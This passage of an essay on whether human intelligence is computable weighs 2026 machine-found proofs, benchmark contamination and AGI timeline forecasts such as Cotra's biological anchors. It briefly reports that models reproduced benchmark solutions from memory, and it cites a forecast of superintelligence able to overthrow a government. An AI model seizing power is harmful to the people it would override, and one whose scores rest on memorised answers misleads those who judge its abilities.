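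Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it does. Go Check Yourself did this in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) by unpacking every definition. The audit confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces and not just the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians found counterexamples in the 1980s. Three separate checkers accepted the proof. When the auditors made the statement false by removing the word "closed", Lean rejected the proof.

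### What the proofs show about human mathematicians

A Turing machine that lists every possible proof would eventually reach each of these, as it would the proof of the fifth busy beaver value, so finding them never strictly required a non-computable ability.

A machine that searched for proofs by trying every possible text would be useless in practice. The invariant subspace proof takes up 3,753 lines of Lean. If each line had only ten characters, chosen from a hundred possibilities, there would be about 10 to the power 75,000 texts of that length to try. Mathematicians avoid this search through what Turing called ingenuity. In 2026, digital computers found proofs of this difficulty in hours or weeks, so a computable shortcut exists for at least these problems. This is evidence against the view that blind search works in principle but only a non-computable faculty could make it short enough.

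The models had learned from centuries of human mathematics, and Alpöge chose the route to the Riemann proof, so a defender of Penrose could argue that the insight still came from people. That is a fair point about credit, and it leaves open whether machines could have developed the same mathematics alone. But the literature and Alpöge's typed instructions are finite texts, which a program can include. Even if a non-computable process in someone's brain had produced them, turning them into new proofs was computable, and that work is a large part of what mathematicians do.

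The results have no bearing on the claim that an idealised mathematician can decide whether any given program stops. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if a particular program never stops. Yedidia and Aaronson's 2016 paper included such a program, a Turing machine with 5,372 states. The November proof therefore shows that this program never stops, but no list of such successes, by people or machines, could establish an ability to judge every program.

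All the Lean proofs also start from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Two of the checkers that the Lean and Mathlib communities used come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, but that formal proof relies on set theory, whose consistency people take on trust. Penrose's exception concerns how people come to see that such axioms are sound, and nobody gave the machines that task.

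Human judgement doesn't look infallible in this record either. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had found one of the Banach-space counterexamples, also claimed to have proved the same result. Penrose regards such mistakes as correctable, and in this case the correction came from a machine.

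### Whether the machines had seen the answers

Landgrebe and Smith object that rising test scores are poor evidence of ability. Language models learn from internet text that may include the test questions and answers. One study they cite found that some commercial models could guess what the wrong options in a multiple-choice test said after researchers had hidden them, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the test.

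SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from public software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

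Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The audit therefore shows that the score was unreliable, but not whether, or by how much, it overstated ability. Landgrebe and Smith also compare scores above 70 per cent on this benchmark with about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that uses some private code. They acknowledge that its tasks are longer and harder, which accounts for some of the gap.

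They predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols "that are absent from their training material". Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this prediction, because no model can have memorised an answer that nobody had. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebraic claim that had been open for decades. For the invariant subspace problem, the published claims about Hilbert spaces gave the wrong answer, so a model that relied on remembering them would have failed.

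The prediction therefore seems false as worded. Landgrebe and Smith could still appeal to their distinction between systems that explicit equations capture and complex systems such as people in their surroundings. A proof has fixed rules, and a machine can check its own attempts, which isn't possible in most of life. Companies also publicise their successes more than their failures, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the models fail. AlphaEvolve's 67 problems are more informative about the failure rate because the researchers reported them all.

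Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that if a benchmark overstated an ability, that doesn't show the ability is absent.

### Where machines still trail people

Physical tasks remain difficult for machines. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Some software engineering also remains difficult. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to a program by whether its maintainers would accept them, the top model in Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1 per cent.

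Even in mathematics, people may keep some advantages. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, writes that AI systems are now better than the best mathematicians at proving results. He still expects some human work to lie beyond their reach, such as unexpected definitions, new viewpoints and some original research. To make this idea exact, he defines a machine's horizon as the set of statements *T* for which

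Pr(the machine proves *T* within budget *B*) ≥ *p*,

where *B* is an amount of computation and *p* is a chosen probability of success. The horizon depends on the budget. With no limit on it, exhaustive search would reach any theorem that people can prove from the same axioms, so such a theorem can lie outside the horizon only because the budget is too small or the search is too inefficient.

The humanoid's 39 failures can't come from a limit on what Turing machines can do either; they reflect the quality of the models' control. The robot and its surroundings are simulated by a computer program, and each attempt is a finite series of digital commands. If any series would complete the task, a machine could find it by restarting the simulation and trying them all, although that would take far too long in practice.

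A real robot has no restart button, and its surroundings aren't a program, so the same proof isn't available. Landgrebe and Smith think machines will never acquire practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that guides most of what people do, because nobody could supply suitable training data. Such a lack of data would be an obstacle to learning the skill even if the skill were entirely computable. It also isn't clear that the data must come from people, since a robot can record what happens when it tries to pick something up and drops it.

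## How forecasts of human-level machines have used the premise

The probability that someone builds AGI on digital computers by a given year is the product of two others:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(computable) × P(AGI by year *t*, if computable).

"Computable" here means that every ability AGI needs is computable. If one of them isn't, no digital computer will ever have it, so that case adds nothing to the total probability. Arguments about Gödel's theorem or the physics of brains affect only P(computable). The other probability depends on hardware, algorithms, money and effort, and on whether anyone stops the work.

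Suppose a forecaster who is certain of the premise gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 100 per cent chance eventually. If they later see a 10 per cent chance that some needed ability is non-computable, these figures fall to 9, 45 and 90 per cent. The doubt caps the eventual probability at 90 per cent but lowers the 2030 figure by only one percentage point. A shortage of chips could easily change the 2030 figure by more than that.

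If AGI has not arrived by 2050, this forecaster should raise the probability that some human ability is non-computable from 10 to about 18 per cent. AGI would certainly be absent in 2050 if such an ability existed, but would otherwise have had an even chance of arriving by then.

### Whether a missing proof of impossibility shows that AGI is possible

In 1955 John McCarthy and three other founders of AI research stated the premise as a conjecture. They proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College based on the idea that people could describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate them. Rapaport, who quotes this proposal, thinks AI is best seen as the branch of computer science that investigates how much of cognition is computable.

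He concludes only that there is "no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed", since no proof that cognition is non-computable has won general acceptance. He sets physical limits aside and says he is not exactly arguing that AI *will* succeed. But he calls intelligence "probably" computable in the title of the section that opens his case, and the lack of such a proof doesn't obviously support that.

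In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given diophantine equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. A mathematician in 1950 could truthfully have said that there was no known mathematical reason why the search for a method should fail, even though it could not have succeeded.

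The lack of a proof is still some evidence against a non-computable human ability, and it is stronger evidence the more likely people would have been to find a proof if the ability existed. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent credence in such an ability. If they think it would have had a 90 per cent chance of leading to an accepted proof by now, the lack of one should lower their credence to about 1 per cent. If they put that chance at 20 per cent, their credence should fall only to about 8 per cent.

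The smaller reduction seems more reasonable, because a proof would need a detailed theory of what people do or of how their brains work, and nobody has either. Rapaport is right that only mathematics can show that a function is non-computable, but whether people compute that function is an empirical question. The better evidence for the premise is that nobody has found a process in the brain that a computer couldn't simulate, and that machines keep acquiring abilities people thought no machine would ever have.

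Even if an ability is computable, a machine with that ability might be impossible to build because it would need more memory than the universe could hold. To conclude that AGI is possible in practice, one also needs a reason to think that the necessary resources are obtainable.

### Chalmers's argument from brain emulation

Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gives an argument that tries to supply this reason:

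1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine, which means copying its workings in enough detail to reproduce what it does.
3. An emulated human brain would be an AI with human-level intelligence.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something such as a nuclear war prevents it.

Unlike Rapaport's argument, brain emulation gives a positive reason to think AGI is possible. A brain is finite, and engineers could in principle copy it without understanding how thinking works. They might well find an easier route to AGI first, but building AGI would be no harder than emulating a brain.

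The first premise doesn't quite imply that the brain is computable. Penrose also thinks the brain is a physical system, so he could call it a machine and still deny that a digital computer could emulate it. If he is right about the physics, engineers might build a non-digital device that uses the same non-computable process, and Chalmers's conclusion could still be true even though digital AGI is impossible.

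Landgrebe and Smith would reject the second premise because they think nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain. According to *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, the most debated assumption is that either an emulation could be conscious or human intelligence doesn't depend on consciousness. If AGI means matching human performance, the emulation only needs to respond as well as a person would.

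Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He bases even this loose date on the premise about people's future skill at emulation, and nothing about computability would narrow it to a decade.

### Dates from hardware: Turing, Moravec and Kurzweil

In his 1950 paper in *Mind*, Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questioning.

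Turing considered hardware and programming effort separately. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he believed that thinking used only a small fraction of it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years to fill the machine's storage, if they never discarded any work. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and teaching it.

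Turing asked for the equivalent of 125 megabytes of storage, which ordinary home computers had by about 2000, roughly when he predicted. Programs took some twenty-five years longer to reach the performance he forecast. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute tests of the kind he described took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the retina, because researchers understood its computations better than the rest of the brain's. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), recounts the forecast in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that a brain does about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and so expected human-level AI at around the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³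 operations per second in 2002, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

In 1998 Moravec revised the calculation. The retina handles about a million image points ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to process each point, so matching a retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in 2022, does about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, so his hardware forecast was very accurate.

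The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a higher figure in 2001 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed in 2023. Judging by the RTX 4090, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 400 times less. His separate prediction that a machine would pass a version of Turing's test by 2029 has done much better than the hardware estimate.

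All three men assumed that a fast enough computer could do what a brain does, but they based their dates on other grounds. Moravec and Kurzweil could have been right about computability and the speed of chips and still have been wrong by decades, because neither man's figure includes the work of finding the program.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include that work by estimating the computation needed to *train* a system as well as to run it. When she released her report, she described its numbers as "very much in flux" (Cotra 2020, *Draft report on AI timelines*). She was forecasting transformative AI, a model that, once many copies of it were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People have often used her dates for AGI too, although it isn't the same thing.

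According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra treated the human brain as a proof of concept that general intelligence is possible. For the brain's speed, she drew on estimates by Carlsmith, who took the premise for granted, so her forecast also depends on it.

She then asked how much computation had gone into "training" the brain. Because there is no single right way to count this, she used six answers, which she called biological anchors. The figures below are total floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second, and they assume the algorithms of 2020:

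| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what a brain does between birth and age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
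| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback over months or years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A few words are enough to show whether a system has become better at predicting text, but it might take years to tell whether it has become better at running a company. Cotra was more uncertain about the right horizon than about anything else, and the choice changes her estimate by a factor of about 100,000.

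For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. If a worm does 10⁴ operations per second, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, is 10⁴¹ operations. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform only about 10²⁴ in 32 years. Cotra's lifetime figure is much higher, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because a low figure would have implied that existing programs, such as DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, were quite likely to be transformative.

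She gave 5 per cent of the weight to the lifetime anchor, 65 per cent to the three neural-network anchors together, and 10 per cent each to the genome and evolution anchors. She reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. A non-computable human ability would be the extreme case of this, because no amount of computation would be enough to reproduce it.

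Cotra converted her estimates of the computation needed into dates by assuming that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two or three years. She also expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy. The model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. A further 10 per cent doubt about computability would lower these to 7, 42 and 70 per cent.

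### Whether the brain says anything about the date

Yudkowsky accepts the premise but rejects the whole method. He thinks we can predict that AGI will arrive eventually, because "the problem must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". He adds that this is the way to bet, though not a logical necessity. He compares timing it to timing powered flight, which some people correctly expected long before 1903 without being able to name the year.

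On his account, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. People can plot the growth of computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much AGI will need. The brain is evidence only of how much evolution needed, and evolution's methods are very unlike an engineer's.

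His best illustration is that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no more reason to expect brains and computers to need similar amounts of computation than similar amounts of power. He points out that most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second and make up for this by working in parallel, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another. He is confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than a brain uses.

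Epoch AI suggests reading Cotra's dates as a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach and a cleverer method could produce AGI sooner. This reading partly answers the objection that her anchors don't resemble the way anyone will actually build AGI, since an upper bound doesn't require them to. But her central estimate of about 2050 looks like a prediction, and most readers took it as one.

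That date has not held up. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Effective computation, which counts both added hardware and more efficient algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6-fold. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. She had based her estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition and had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

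Alexander also thinks Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late but wrong about the cause. Progress since 2020 came largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra expected, and not from a completely new approach. Yudkowsky's claim that the brain doesn't tell us how much computation AGI needs is harder to test until someone has built AGI.

A rough extrapolation shows how the anchors compare with the largest training runs of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Real computation has grown about 3.6-fold a year, which would put the largest runs at around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With better algorithms included, that is worth about 10²⁹ FLOP at the efficiency of 2020, which is more than the lifetime anchor and about a thousand times less than the short-horizon one. If growth in effective computation stayed constant, it would reach the anchors in these years:

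| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates in both columns are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing at this pace forever, and its growth slows in Cotra's own model. Still, correcting one growth rate brings the long-horizon anchor forward by eleven years. A 10 per cent doubt about computability would have moved her median much less.

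### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on what AI systems can already do. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model was estimated to succeed half the time at tasks of about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

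The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group's members were less satisfied with task length as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what task length would correspond to this milestone, or whether any finite length would. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and they also use AI companies' revenue.

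The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 per cent, according to the notes to an episode of the Limitless Podcast. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He was impressed by the year's mathematical results and thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, since both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He also cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own AI.

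Patel acknowledges that the successes are mainly in tasks whose results people can check. He quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies mostly need better training methods, which they can test, rather than deep new theories.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that a burst of rapid progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. The two differ mainly over whether AI systems could go on improving AI research many times over with a fixed supply of chips. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave a one-in-three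 chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly research will speed up, and both forecasts are compatible with the premise. If they had both left out a 10 per cent chance that some needed ability is non-computable, correcting for it would lower Erdil's 20 per cent to 18 and a figure of 50 per cent for Kokotajlo to 45, narrowing the gap only from 30 points to 27. The correction might be smaller still for the automation of AI research, because that work might not require a non-computable ability.

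Surveys of researchers also contain little about computability. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites one that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of 475 researchers, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who think this may still expect a different kind of program to produce it.

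In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. The questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording influenced the answers far more than a modest doubt about computability would have.

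By contrast, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

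Penrose and Bringsjord argue that the mind is non-computable, but they don't attach a probability to the claim. Someone who found their arguments fairly persuasive might put the chance that they are right at 30 per cent. That would reduce a 50 per cent forecast of AGI by 2040 to 35 per cent and limit the chance of ever reaching AGI on digital computers to 70 per cent.
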